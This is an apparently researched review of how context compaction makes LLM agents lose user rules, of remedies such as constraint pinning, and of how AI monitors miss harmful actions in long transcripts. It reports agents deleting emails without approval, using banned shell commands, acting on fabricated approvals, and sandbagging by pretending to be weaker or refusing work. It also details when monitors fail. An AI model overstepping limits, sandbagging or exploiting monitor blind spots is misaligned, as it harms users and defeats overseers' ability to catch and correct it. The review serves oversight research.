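GLM-5.1 never broke a rule after compaction in the main test, but this could be because it behaves cautiously or because it writes good summaries. To find out which, Chen had three models act on one another's summaries in the company-rule tasks. The table shows the percentage of violations, with 15 sessions per cell.

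| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93 | 53 | 33 |
| GLM | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude | 60 | 53 | 47 |

All three agents rarely broke the rules when they worked from GLM's summaries. GLM itself broke them in 53% of sessions when it worked from DeepSeek's or Claude's summaries, so its good record with its own summaries came from the summaries. The average violation rate across agents ranged from 9% with GLM's summaries to 60% with DeepSeek's. Each agent's own rate, averaged across summaries, ranged from 29% for Claude to 55% for DeepSeek.

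The summarizer therefore mattered most, but Chen overstates its effect by writing that violations track the summarizer and "not the agent". When both agents used DeepSeek's summaries, Claude broke the rules about a third as often as DeepSeek did. Agents behave differently when they can't see a rule, and some may be cautious enough to partly make up for its absence.

How well a model summarizes also depends on the length limit. When Chen cut the limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. The main experiment deliberately used a tight limit, so its 30% figure is closer to a stress-test result than an estimate for ordinary use.

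A more generous limit isn't enough by itself. The summaries in the other study were several hundred tokens long and still lost most of the rules. They had to cover about 100,000 tokens, and on average the compacted text was 182 times shorter than the original. Repeated compaction also adds to the risk. In another of Chen's tests, violations rose from 0% to 78% over four rounds.

Chen also tested the summarization component of LangMem, an existing memory library for agents. With it, GLM broke the rules in 70% of 20 sessions and DeepSeek in 95%. GLM's good summaries in the main test evidently depended on the setup as well as the model. In the research histories, changing only the prompt raised GPT-5.4-mini's retention from 26% to 98%.

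### Keeping rules outside the summary

The simplest remedy is to ask the summarizer to keep every rule. When Wang and colleagues added this request to the Anthropic prompt, most of the rules in the chat histories were still lost, but retention rose from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3-30B.

Keeping lasting instructions in a separate list worked much better. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, checked each user message as it arrived for instructions meant to last and added them to the list, which the software placed after the summary at every compaction. The table compares the results of the two methods, averaged over the summarizers.

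| Histories | Rules kept in the summary | Rules kept in the list | Compliance with summary only | Compliance with the list added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 11.6% | 93.7% | 54.4% | 96.2% |
| Research | 5.4% | 95.1% | 53.7% | 96.3% |
| Chat | 1.1% | 90.3% | 53.9% | 93.4% |

The small model has an easier task than the summarizer because it examines one message at a time, without weighing a rule against 100,000 tokens of other material. It also decides soon after the user states the rule. Reading all the user messages in a history took at most 13 seconds.

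Part of the improvement comes from the list's position near the end of the input, just before the next request. The model followed rules there far more often than rules at the start of a complete history. Software could get the same benefit without compacting anything by repeating the list from time to time.

Chen tested a similar method, constraint pinning, which copies each rule word for word into the context after every compaction. It brought violations back to 0% in all seven models and added about 47 tokens. It also didn't make agents refuse too much. In a separate test on three models, agents completed 99% of permitted actions with pinning, compared with 90% when the rule was in the full history.

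The same approach works for facts. In an experiment in *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026), a coding agent had to remember ten facts through repeated compaction. Without a separate memory, its context contained none of them after 106 of 108 compactions. With a separate memory, the software put all ten back every time. Losing information can also lead an agent to break a rule it still has. The agent without the memory eventually recovered the facts by searching saved session files with shell commands, even though every stage of the task repeated a ban on using the shell.

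The software in that experiment reloaded the project's main instruction files after compaction but restored nothing that the agent knew only from the conversation, so it matters where a user writes a rule. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* explains that Yue's instruction could be lost because it was in the chat, whereas OpenClaw's MEMORY.md file survives compaction. After the incident, the agent wrote the instruction into that file. In Chen's tests, however, memory entries were almost as vulnerable as user messages, because the software had loaded them into the part of the history that it later compacted. Saving a rule to a file therefore helps only if the software puts the rule back into the context.

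Another option is to keep user messages word for word instead of summarizing them. Woolford and Suzuki built an extension for Pi that does this. It also keeps all of the agent's visible text and removes tool outputs and reasoning. In their test, based on a single coding session, the agent stuck to its earlier plan about twice as often as with Pi's default summary. The agent had made that plan itself, so the test doesn't measure how well the method preserves a user's rules. Keeping the exact messages should preserve them, but it saves less space in a long chat, where user messages make up much of the history.

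Lists of rules also have limits. Chen notes that pinning works only for rules that software can quote, so it cannot cover expectations that nobody has stated. The list in the other study grows as users add rules, but the paper describes no step for deleting one, so a rule that the user has withdrawn could remain in force. A list also shows the model a rule without enforcing it. In the inbox experiment, the agent deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions right after the user had repeated the instruction. If the deletion tool had required the user's approval, the agent could not have deleted an email without it, whether the agent had lost the instruction or ignored it.

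## Long coding tasks that survive summarization, and what they lose

An agent can lose a rule during compaction and still finish its job, so counting dropped rules doesn't measure how much compaction harms the work. Salle and colleagues measured both in a study of tasks that take agents hours, published in October 2026. More frequent compaction hardly changed the scores of two newer models, but many summaries left out rules from the task prompt.

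### Many compactions compared with few

The team ran every agent in OpenCode, an open-source program for coding agents, so that differences between such programs couldn't affect the results. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview accept about a million tokens, and the older GPT-5.3-Codex accepts 400,000. None of them is among the strongest models of late 2026. The tasks came from three benchmarks:

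- PaperBench asks an agent to write code that reproduces the results of a machine-learning paper. The team used three of its 20 papers, and an AI judge graded the code without running it.
- ProgramBench asks for a working copy of a program that the agent can run but whose source code it can't see. The team used two programs.
- PostTrainBench asks an agent to improve a small language model through further training. The team used two models and three target tests.

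The main experiment varied the context length that triggered compaction, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. At the lowest threshold, GPT-5.4 compacted its history about 15 times per run, GPT-5.3-Codex 28 times and Claude 5 times. At the highest, all three averaged two compactions or fewer, so the study compares runs with many compactions to runs with few, rather than to runs with none.

Claude and GPT-5.4 scored about the same at every threshold. GPT-5.3-Codex scored about 0.60 on PaperBench at thresholds of 260,000 tokens and above, level with the other models, but only 0.38 at 160,000. Its ProgramBench scores stayed about the same, and the PostTrainBench scores varied too much to support a conclusion for any model. Gemini rarely compacted, so its results are not very informative.

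GPT-5.3-Codex compacted more often than GPT-5.4, but that doesn't fully explain its drop in performance. Its performance began to decline after about eight compactions, while GPT-5.4 showed no decline even in runs with 16 or more. Salle and colleagues suggest that newer models may write better summaries and recover better from them, or that models built for million-token contexts may have had more training in continuing from a summary.

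The team ran each task twice per setting, so each PaperBench score comes from six runs on three papers. That could be enough to reveal a 22-point drop, but a five-point drop could easily go unnoticed. The scores also exclude runs that produced no valid submission, which were common on the other two benchmarks.

### Saving the history doesn't help

At the 160,000-token threshold, the team compared five ways of compacting. The table shows PaperBench scores.

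| Method | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent summarizes its own history | Baseline | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Same, and the software clears old tool outputs | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Same, and the software saves the full history to a file | No clear change | No clear change | 0.24 |
| The software removes older reasoning before the summary | No clear change | 0.43 | No clear change |
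| A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, writes the summary | No clear change | 0.43 | 0.18 |

No method was reliably better than the default summary on any benchmark. The result for the saved file is the most surprising, because the agent could in principle recover every lost detail from it, and each summary included the file's location. Claude and GPT-5.4 may have had little to gain, since frequent compaction hadn't lowered their scores. GPT-5.3-Codex had more to gain but scored lower with the file than without it, although six runs are too few to show that the file caused the drop.

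*CliffCompaction* (2026) suggests why agents might ignore such a file. If a summary is mostly right, the model proceeds as if the summary were complete and doesn't go back to the documentation or code. Recording how often the agents opened the saved history, and what they looked for, would test this.

Software could instead summarize the full history again for every request, but that would be slow and expensive. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) estimates that turning 800,000 tokens into a 100,000-token summary with Claude Fable 5 would cost $13 and take at least 26 minutes. Most agents therefore store the full transcript but work only from the latest summary, which they wrote partly from the previous one.

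### Rules that disappear while the score holds

The ProgramBench prompt contains three rules against cheating. The agent must not copy the original program into its submission, must not use the internet, and must write its own implementation. In this setup, the summary replaced the entire context, including the task prompt, so a rule remained only if the summary repeated it. The summarization instructions included a request for constraints that should persist.

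| Model | Rules missing per summary (of 3) | Summaries missing all three |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 0% |

On average across the models, 0.92 rules were missing after the first compaction, 1.93 after the tenth and 2.65 after the thirtieth. Salle and colleagues explain that nothing restores a rule once a summary has dropped it, so the losses build up. The mix of models probably also contributes to the rise. Claude compacted far less often than the GPT models, so most of the later summaries must come from the models that drop more rules.

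Developers can avoid this particular loss by keeping the original task prompt in front of every summary. *RECAP* (2026), which trains agents to work with compaction, does this. But this approach wouldn't protect instructions that users add later, which are common in real use, so Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions. An AI judge extracted 269 user instructions from them.

The next summary kept 81% of these instructions. It lost 6.2% of those about what to build, 35.9% of those about how to work, and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. The sixfold difference is based on small numbers, since only 39 instructions were about how to work and about 14 of them were lost. A second judge from another developer put the overall loss at 24.5% instead of 19%, but also found the fewest losses among instructions about what to build.

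The study provides only weak evidence that omitting rules from summaries led to violations. In ProgramBench runs with no violation before the first compaction, agents broke a rule before the next compaction in 23 of 3,940 cases where the summary had dropped it (0.6%) and 3 of 1,040 where it had been kept (0.3%). In the real sessions, agents violated 7 of 24 dropped instructions that became relevant again (29%) and 26 of 137 preserved ones (19%). Chance could explain either difference. Of the 12 Claude runs that broke a rule, 10 did so before any compaction.

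In the inbox experiment by Wang and colleagues, by contrast, the agent obeyed the user's instruction before compaction but deleted emails without approval afterward. One reason for the difference may be that deleting emails was an obvious next step for the inbox agent, whereas a ProgramBench agent can often finish its task without going online.

Ordinary scores would not reflect such violations. Salle and colleagues gave zero to every run that broke a rule. The average score was then 0.03 below the norm for the task in runs with no compaction and 0.28 below it in runs with 32 or more compactions. Longer runs compact more often and also have more time to break a rule, so this difference doesn't show that compaction caused the violations.

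### What an agent can recover from its files

Salle and colleagues call these benchmarks "compaction-friendly" because the goal never changes and the agent's progress stays on disk. An agent that forgets which functions it has written can check the source code, but it won't find the ban on internet access there. This would explain why scores hold up while rules disappear, though the team didn't test the explanation by removing the files.

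In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) came closer to such a test. They chose 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts without compaction: 79 web searches, 96 bug fixes and 25 tasks in a simulated workplace. They stopped one successful run of each task after a quarter, half or three-quarters of its steps. Each of 12 models then wrote a summary a tenth as long as the history, and the agent continued from that summary and the original task prompt.

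The team also had the agent continue without any summary. For the bug fixes, they tried this both with the files as the agent had left them and with the original files. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved. The rows with a summary are averages over the 12 models.

| What the agent had to continue from | Stopped at 25% | Stopped at 50% | Stopped at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixes: original files, no summary | 48.5 | 35.5 | 15.6 |
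| Bug fixes: edited files, no summary | 66.7 | 58.1 | 71.9 |
| Bug fixes: edited files and summary | 64.0 | 72.7 | 86.1 |
| Web search: no summary | 26.9 | 15.4 | 7.4 |
| Web search: summary | 52.9 | 42.6 | 34.6 |

When the agent was stopped three-quarters of the way through a bug fix, the edited files alone raised the success rate by 56 points, and the summary added another 14. A web search leaves no files, so the summary has to hold everything the agent has learned. When the agent was stopped later, it had more findings to summarize and fewer steps left to repeat lost work. Each figure comes from about 30 tasks, with different tasks at each stopping point, so differences of a few points mean little. The 56-point gain is too large to dismiss this way, and it is the best evidence that files compensate for what summaries lose.

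Summaries do worst when any detail might matter and the details aren't saved in a file. Tirmazi and colleagues gave Anthropic's compaction service a list of 15,000 items and told it that every later question would be whether a given item was on the list. After compaction, the answers were close to random guesses. A Bloom filter, a standard data structure for such questions, made far fewer errors in the same amount of space. Prose may therefore be a poor format for some information, even when the summarizer knows what the questions will be.

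### Why the two benchmark studies disagree

Agents working from summaries solved an average of 56.7% of the 200 tasks. Summaries by Claude Opus 5 gave the best result, 68.5%. The two teams measured different things, so these figures can't be compared directly with the flat scores in the other study, which look much better.

One difference between the studies is how much time an agent has to recover. After a stop, Chen and colleagues gave the agent only as many actions as the original run had left. More than 90% of the failures in each category came from running out of actions. An agent that spent five actions rereading files could fail for that reason alone. In the other study, agents had at least six hours, and a Claude run on ProgramBench took about 1,400 steps, so a few steps of rereading would hardly matter.

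Because the limit is tight, the shortfall from 100% also overstates the damage from summarization. A new attempt may take more steps than the original by chance, even if the agent has forgotten nothing. Continuing from the full history under the same limit would show how often this happens, but the paper compares summaries only with having no history. Its comparisons between summarizers are more reliable, because every continuation of a task had the same limit.

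The length of the summaries matters too. The bug-fix histories averaged only 2,300 to 5,500 tokens when the team stopped them, so a tenth of that was a few hundred tokens at most. A summary of a 160,000-token history could be many times longer and still be less than a tenth of the original. The average also includes the web searches, which have no counterpart in the other study. On bug fixes stopped late, the setting most like a long coding run, agents solved 86.1% despite the limits.

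Some models do worse after summarization even when they can reopen their files. In *Beyond Token Savings*, Satish, Sinha and colleagues (2026) ran nearly 35,000 tests with three open-weight models on shorter coding tasks, always keeping the task prompt. When Qwen3.5-35B summarized its whole history, its success rate on bug fixes was 11 percentage points lower than with the full history. Clearing old tool outputs saved about as many tokens and barely lowered the success rate. Much of the text removed by clearing comes from files the agent can open again, while summarizing also rewrites the record of the agent's decisions. On a second set of command-line tasks, 11 of the 12 methods for shortening the history lowered Qwen's success rate by 5 to 13 points.

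Without compaction, a model often has to stop early on a task that doesn't fit in its context. *CompactionRL* (2026) reports that turning on compaction generally improved models' coding scores, because it let them work for up to four times as many tokens. Compaction can therefore raise scores even if each summary loses some information.

### Open questions that turn into conclusions

Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Sol list what an agent needed to know to continue each task, about 28 items on average, and check every summary against the list. The summaries preserved 69.1% of the items, omitted 25.3% and distorted 5.6%. The agent may notice an omission and fill it, for instance by reading a file, but a distortion is harder to catch because the agent seems to have the answer already.

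The failed runs partly fit this distinction. Agents repeated finished work 18 points more often when the summary had omitted an important fact. They acted on unverified guesses 10 points more often when the summary had changed or lost a goal or constraint. These are correlations, and the AI annotator could have made some of the same mistakes as the summarizers.

One common error in the summaries was stating a guess as a settled conclusion. This occurred in 56.7% of runs that failed before using up their actions and 46.0% of those that ran out of actions. These percentages cover only failed runs, so they don't show how much the error raises the risk of failure.

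In one web search, the agent was trying to identify a literary critic, and spam pages presented the question as a crossword clue. Qwen 3.7 Plus's summary included the false clue that the critic's name had seven letters, but the agent still found the answer, Chinua Achebe. GPT-5.6-Sol's summary of the same history highlighted a promising search result that the agent had never opened and marked it as unconfirmed. The agent checked it and finished in three steps, compared with 49 in the original run. Summarizing can therefore also help, if the summary makes clear what the agent has and hasn't verified.

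Distortion can also affect coding when the agent has made a decision but not yet acted on it. In the session studied by Woolford and Suzuki, the agent had chosen a way to clean up text copied from the screen but hadn't written any of the code. The researchers restarted the session from that point repeatedly. Without compaction, Qwen3.8-27B followed the plan in all 15 runs. With Pi's default summary, it did so in 13 of 35, and in most of the runs that changed course, the agent wrongly concluded that the plan was impossible.

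GPT-6.1 Terra, a newer model, followed the plan in none of 20 runs with the default summary. Every summary described the session as a finished investigation that had found no way to do it. When the researchers' own software kept the agent's visible messages word for word, Terra followed the plan in 14 of 20 runs. Terra couldn't see the earlier reasoning that stated the decision in either condition, so the visible messages must have contained enough clues to infer it. This is a single session, and the researchers didn't run Terra without compaction, so the result can't show how often such reversals happen.

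### Claims that lose their source

A summary can also preserve a claim but lose its source. Suppose an agent's notes say "The user lives in Seattle". The user may have told the agent this, or the agent may have read it in someone else's report. Only the user's own statement should allow the agent to change the user's profile. If the note omits the source, the agent can't tell from it whether the change is allowed, and could treat a secondhand report as the user's own statement.

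Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) call this authority collapse in *When Memory Becomes Authority*. They studied long-term memory, which agents carry from one task to another, rather than compaction within a task. Their test has 350 pairs of histories, and both histories in a pair contain the same claim. In one, the user makes the claim. In the other, it comes only from a source that can't authorize the action, such as a tool result or the agent's own suggestion.

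The team tested seven methods of writing memories with each of seven models. Authority collapse occurred at least once in 48 of the 49 combinations, and the remaining one stored none of the unauthorized claims. Individual claims gained authority less often than that count suggests. On average, the memories left out 74.0% of the unauthorized claims, kept 8.2% with their limits intact, and treated 17.8% as having more authority than their source allowed. About two-thirds of the claims that survived had therefore gained authority.

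The team then gave models a stored claim without its source and a task that depended on it. The models took the action in 50.3% of cases where it was unauthorized and 49.4% of cases where it was authorized, so they couldn't tell the two apart. Mentioning the source in the memory's text lowered the unauthorized rate only to 40.5%. A separate label showing what the claim could authorize lowered it to 5.8%, and the models took authorized actions slightly more often.

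In a test that ran from writing a memory to acting on it, automatic labels cut forbidden actions from 59 of 350 cases to none, while task success stayed at about 40%. The test used a simple policy in which only the user can authorize an action, and real permissions can be more complicated. The labels also can't recover a claim that the memory never stored.

Compaction summaries can also contain false permissions. Woolford and Suzuki cite earlier work in which agents' summaries of their own sessions included approvals with no basis in the history, and those approvals led to unauthorized actions.

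## Overseers reading long agent transcripts

An agent's transcript can be far too long for a person to read, so AI companies have a second model, called a monitor, read it and flag harmful or forbidden actions. Like an agent whose context is nearly full, the monitor can either read everything and risk overlooking such an action, or work from a digest that may omit it. Transcripts from coding agents often exceed 500,000 tokens, but earlier tests of monitors rarely went beyond 100,000.

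### Accuracy on long transcripts

*Classifier Context Rot*, a May 2026 paper from the Anthropic Fellows Program, measured how much accuracy monitors lose as transcripts get longer. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for a yes-or-no verdict on whether an agent had done anything harmful. One test used transcripts from the MonitorBench benchmark in which the agent turns off a firewall. The other used a real coding session that was harmless except for one obviously harmful command.

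When 800,000 tokens of harmless activity came before the MonitorBench transcripts, the models missed the harmful actions 2 to 30 times more often. That ratio depends on how often a model missed them to begin with. A rise from 1% to 30% multiplies the misses by 30 and a rise from 30% to 60% doubles them, but both add about 30 missed actions per hundred. The team adjusted the prompt for each model to keep false alarms on clean transcripts below 2%, but didn't measure the rate precisely. Comparing one model across lengths is therefore more reliable than comparing different models.

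In both tests, results were worst in the middle of the context. With 500,000 tokens before the MonitorBench transcript and 100,000 after it, a monitor that answered without extended reasoning caught only 5% of the harmful actions. Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning also got worse, but by much less. The monitor's question doesn't name the thing to look for, as a question about a single distinctive fact would.

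The researchers tried several remedies:

- **More reasoning** usually helped. GPT-5.4 was an exception on the lengthened MonitorBench transcripts, and Opus 4.6 didn't use a larger reasoning budget when it had one.
- **Repeated checks** also helped. The monitor judged the transcript at several points, each time reading everything up to that point, so some checks came soon after the harmful action. Ten evenly spaced checks of an 800,000-token transcript add up to 4.4 million tokens of input, although the software can reuse the KV cache for the parts they share.
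- **Reminders** after every tool call to look for harmful actions helped with the obvious commands, but not with MonitorBench transcripts that had 300,000 tokens on either side.
- **Further training** of GPT-4.1 on similar examples greatly improved its detection of obvious commands but made no significant difference on MonitorBench.

All the harmful actions fell within a short stretch of the transcript, and the researchers expect monitors to do worse when the evidence is spread out.

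Newer models also do worse on longer inputs. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, collected 100 real coding sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent had decided on its own. Monitor models saw only what came before the objection and had to identify the decision and point to the messages or tool results that revealed it. On average, GPT-5.6 Luna, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 found at least one correct piece of evidence in 66.7% of sessions in the shortest third and 42.2% in the longest third, where sessions typically ran to about 86,000 tokens. Long sessions may be harder for reasons other than length, so this is weaker evidence about length than the May experiment, which added harmless text to the same transcripts.

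An oversight system can also miss harmful transcripts that its monitor flags, because later filters may drop them or human reviewers may not act on them. Anthropic tests its monitors on constructed transcripts of harmful behavior. By early 2026 it had published how often the monitors flag these transcripts, but not how many of the flagged ones then pass through later filters to a human reviewer. If a monitor flags 90% of harmful transcripts, the filters keep 80% of those, and reviewers act on 90% of what they see, about 65% of the harmful transcripts lead to action.

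### When more careful reading doesn't help

Longer sessions don't make every monitor worse. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) tested seven monitors on artificial sessions of 2 to 64 turns. Two older open-weight models, Mistral-24B and Qwen-2.5-72B, were nearly perfect on short sessions but barely better than chance on long ones, losing up to 39 percentage points. The other five stayed level or improved by up to 9 points. The average over all seven falls smoothly with length, although no single model behaved that way. Results on short sessions didn't predict which two models would get worse.

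These figures may not carry over to ordinary monitoring because the task was unusual. A service held data about several customers, and the monitor had to decide whether an answer to one customer had exposed another's data. The monitor received two runs of the same request, with different data for the other customer, and a rule that any difference between the answers meant a leak. Monitors that saw only one run scored between 49.6% and 50.3% at every length, which is chance level.

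A better reader couldn't have done better, because the evidence was missing from the transcript. If P₀ is the probability distribution of transcripts from a sound system and P₁ is the distribution from a leaking one, any monitor that reads a single transcript is limited by

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ · TV(P₀, P₁)

Balanced accuracy is the average of a monitor's accuracy on sound cases and its accuracy on leaking cases. The total variation distance (TV) is 0 when both systems produce each transcript equally often, and 1 when no transcript could come from both. If the leak shows one plausible address instead of another, TV can be 0, and the monitor can then do no better than chance, but if it shows a blood type where an address should be, TV is 1 and a perfect monitor is possible.

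Yet in the second case, where a 20-line program scored 100%, nine language models averaged only 60.9%. When Xu added one instruction, to check whether the value was the right kind for the field, the average for the seven models in that test rose from 58.9% to 83.8%. These exchanges were only two lines long, so many of the misses came from the lack of instructions on what to check, not from the length of the text.

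### Reading in chunks

Suppose a user tells an agent to spend no more than $500 in total, and the agent makes seven $80 purchases over several hours, for a total of $560. A monitor that reads the transcript in short chunks may miss the overspending, because no single purchase exceeds the limit and most chunks don't contain the limit.

Scoring a transcript in chunks works better than scoring it whole when the evidence is in one place. In a 30-hour project, researchers had GPT-4.1 mini look for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in 553 transcripts from MALT, a dataset from the evaluation organization METR. The transcripts were up to 150,000 tokens long. The model scored either the whole transcript or chunks of 20 messages, in which case the highest chunk score became the transcript's score.

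Of the cases that the whole-transcript monitor missed, chunked reading caught about 93% of those in which the agent solved only part of a problem, 86% of those in which it pretended to be a weaker model, and 45% of those in which it refused to work. It hardly helped with sabotage. Neither method caught any of the 53 cases in which the agent reasoned about irrelevant aspects of its task, or any of the 17 in which it gave up early. Chunking helped on the shorter transcripts as well as the longer ones, so it does more than counteract length. Most of the agents were prompted to underperform, and the monitor was a small model, so the gain could differ in other settings.

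Taking the highest score can also raise the number of false alarms. If a monitor wrongly flags a fraction f of harmless chunks, and its errors are independent, it wrongly flags a harmless transcript of n chunks with probability

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless chunks and its errors are independent, a harmless transcript split into 50 chunks has a 39% chance of at least one false alarm. The sandbagging test had no false alarms from chunking, but it included only 293 harmless transcripts.

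*Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) shows that reading in pieces can fail even in short runs. Its 248 agent runs averaged 7.9 steps, and signals from individual steps didn't reveal whether the agent was still doing the task the user had authorized. Overlapping the chunks wouldn't solve this if the task description were far from the step that departed from it. Giving the monitor the original instructions with every chunk would help with the $500 limit, but the monitor would still need to carry the running total from one chunk to the next.

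### Running summaries and digests

A monitor can also carry information between chunks in a running summary, which it rewrites after each one. A good summary of the shopping session would record "$240 of $500 spent so far". A poor one would record "bought office supplies, within budget", which is true after three purchases but misleading after seven. The monitor also has to judge which details matter before it sees what comes later. If each update had a 95% chance of keeping a minor clue, the clue would have a 36% chance of surviving 20 updates.

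*TRACE* (2026), a paper on detecting unsafe agent behavior, describes selecting rare safety cues from long, noisy runs as a bottleneck and warns against reducing them to "brittle summaries". It mentions MAGE, a monitor that keeps a running "shadow memory" to detect threats that develop over many steps. Running summaries of ordinary documents often lost content from the middle, which is another reason for caution.

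A record with a narrower purpose can do better. Xu cites work by Hills, Caspary and Cooper Stickland on harmful changes spread across several contributions to a software project. Monitors given only more of the project's history still missed many of these changes. Adding a monitor that tracked suspicious connections from one contribution to the next cut the share of gradual attacks that escaped detection from 93% to 47%. The record carried between contributions evidently helped more than extra raw text did.

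*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes a related method that Anthropic has used on real traffic. A model first condenses each interaction, which can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long, to a few hundred tokens. A second pass then summarizes hundreds of these summaries, usually from one user, and cites the interactions that support its conclusions. Because the model summarizes each interaction from the source, errors don't build up as they can in a running summary. The second pass can reveal harm that no single interaction shows. For instance, one click on a button might be part of testing a website, but thousands of clicks might be advertising fraud.

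Anthropic staff compared a sample of the first-level summaries with the originals. They judged 96% accurate enough and 98% complete enough to decide whether the activity was harmful. These ratings are encouraging, but they allow for minor omissions, and even a small share of errors could include many of the rare interactions that matter most. The higher-level reports are harder to check. Reviewers opened the cited interactions and a random sample of others only after agreeing that a report suggested misuse. If a report made harmful use look harmless, reviewers would usually not go back to the source.

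### Ledgers of evidence

A ledger is a list of facts with fields fixed in advance. For the shopping session, it could have a row for every purchase, with the amount and the step number. A monitor with that ledger can add up the amounts and compare the total with the $500 limit.

Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Paranoid Monitors*, tested this on an agent that pays a user's debts to friends. This is a different team from the Yang and colleagues who studied long summaries. The harmful runs included payments to the wrong person, several payments that together broke a rule, and spending from a category the user had excluded. Seven Claude models, from the 3.5 to the 4.5 generation, scored each run from 1 (not suspicious) to 5. The main measure was

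suspicion gap = average score of harmful runs − average score of harmless runs.

In runs longer than 50,000 tokens, the gap for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was close to zero when it judged the whole transcript. In some long runs, monitors gave the harmless versions higher scores. Under the ledger method, the model read the transcript and listed the relevant facts in one call, then judged only the list in a second call. The gap was then above 1.5 for most kinds of violation. The weakest model, Claude Haiku 3.5, gained little on the more complex violations.

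The separation into two stages probably accounts for only part of this gain. The ledger prompts listed the facts to collect for each kind of violation, while the whole-transcript monitor had only a general instruction to look for concerning behavior. It was also instructed not to treat actions as suspicious just because they lacked explicit authorization, which could have led it to excuse some of the violations. In Xu's experiment, one sentence about what to check raised accuracy by 25 points without any ledger. A fairer comparison would give the whole-transcript monitor the same list.

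Haiku 4.5 also refused to judge at least 80% of the runs in which the evidence was spread over multiple payments, apparently because it read the request as asking for help with a crime. Asking for a neutral list of facts avoided the refusals. But even when the ledger contained every payment, its neutral wording sometimes obscured why they mattered together, and the second stage then gave lower scores.

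A ledger can also omit a whole category of evidence because it has no field for it. If the shopping ledger records only amounts, it can't show that the user had forbidden one of the items bought. Xu measured a similar trade-off when comparing two runs. Monitors that compared only the requested field detected 99.7% of leaks in that field but 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the answer. Monitors that looked for any difference detected 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere but also flagged 75.7% of clean cases.

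Sun and colleagues avoid some of this loss by linking to the evidence instead of rewriting it. Their software divides a transcript into paragraphs and tool calls, gives each an identifier, and keeps its original wording. It then groups them by request, action and response, and by the task they belong to, without calling a language model. The table compares monitors that read the original transcript with monitors that read this "evidence graph", on the sessions where a user later objected. The second pair of columns shows AI judges' ratings, from 0 to 1, of how well the monitor described the decision.

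| Model | Found evidence, transcript | Found evidence, graph | Described decision, transcript | Described decision, graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 53% | 57% | 0.460 | 0.485 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 54% | 58% | 0.513 | 0.508 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55% | 61% | 0.480 | 0.493 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48% | 60% | 0.378 | 0.480 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 54% | 60% | 0.415 | 0.480 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 34% | 37% | 0.258 | 0.280 |
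| Kimi K3 | 55% | 61% | 0.420 | 0.505 |
| GLM-5.3 | 51% | 57% | 0.443 | 0.518 |

All eight models found evidence more often with the graph. Most of the gains are only 3 to 6 sessions out of 100, so the consistent direction is more convincing than any one result. In the longest third of sessions, the average for the three models in the length comparison rose by about 11 points. Still, no model found any of the right evidence in more than 61% of sessions. Terra found the evidence more often but described the decision no better, so models still need to understand what a decision means for the user, even when the evidence is better organized.

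### Do lossy internal summaries cause the misses?

In the May experiment, the monitors had every word of the transcript, so if lossy summaries caused their mistakes, those summaries must have been internal. The best clue is that the monitors could identify the obvious harmful commands when the transcript stopped immediately afterward, but often failed to report them when more text followed.

The shortened and full transcripts are identical up to the end of the harmful command. Because attention is causal, an ordinary transformer computes the same KV cache entries for the command in both cases, and it can still attend to them when it gives its verdict. The failure must therefore come from how the model uses this information afterward.

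The experiment didn't examine or change the models' internal states, so we can only infer what happens at that stage. The verdict might depend on later tokens whose states no longer record the command, which would be a lossy summary. Attention to the command might also become too diluted to affect the answer, or the model might read the command and judge it less harshly after so much routine work. The three models' designs aren't public, either. If they merge older cache entries, as DeepSeek-V4 does, the exact command might no longer be readable by the end.

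Some of the evidence doesn't fit the lossy-summary explanation well. Misses also increased when all the added text came before the MonitorBench transcript, which left little text after the harmful action. Most of the Claude models in the ledger study could extract specific facts from runs of more than 50,000 tokens when asked for them.

A monitor might also stop looking too soon. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that four leading models gave up on long searches, or offered uncertain wrong answers, well before they ran out of context. A monitor that concludes "nothing harmful" could be making a similar mistake, though searching for an answer is a different task from judging a finished transcript.

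Reminders might help for more than one reason. The tokens of a reminder placed just after a command can attend to that command, so they might store a judgment that the model reads when giving its verdict. In that case, an internal summary would be improving detection. Or repeating the instruction might just make the model more careful. Researchers could test this by running an open-weight monitor on a transcript with a harmful command and replacing the cached states at the next reminder with those from a harmless version of the transcript. If the verdict changed to "no", the model was relying on the reminder's states. Blocking the verdict from attending to the command would test whether the model reads the command directly.

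### What an auditor needs from a compacted run

An auditor investigating the $560 of purchases would want to know whether the agent ignored the user's limit or lost it in compaction. The full log shows that the user set a limit and the agent exceeded it, so someone who reads only the log could conclude that the agent disobeyed an instruction still in its context. The summaries show when the limit disappeared, but someone who reads only those may never learn that it existed. The auditor needs both, along with a record of what the agent's context contained at each purchase. Without the summary from the OpenClaw email incident, for example, outsiders can't check whether compaction removed the user's instruction.

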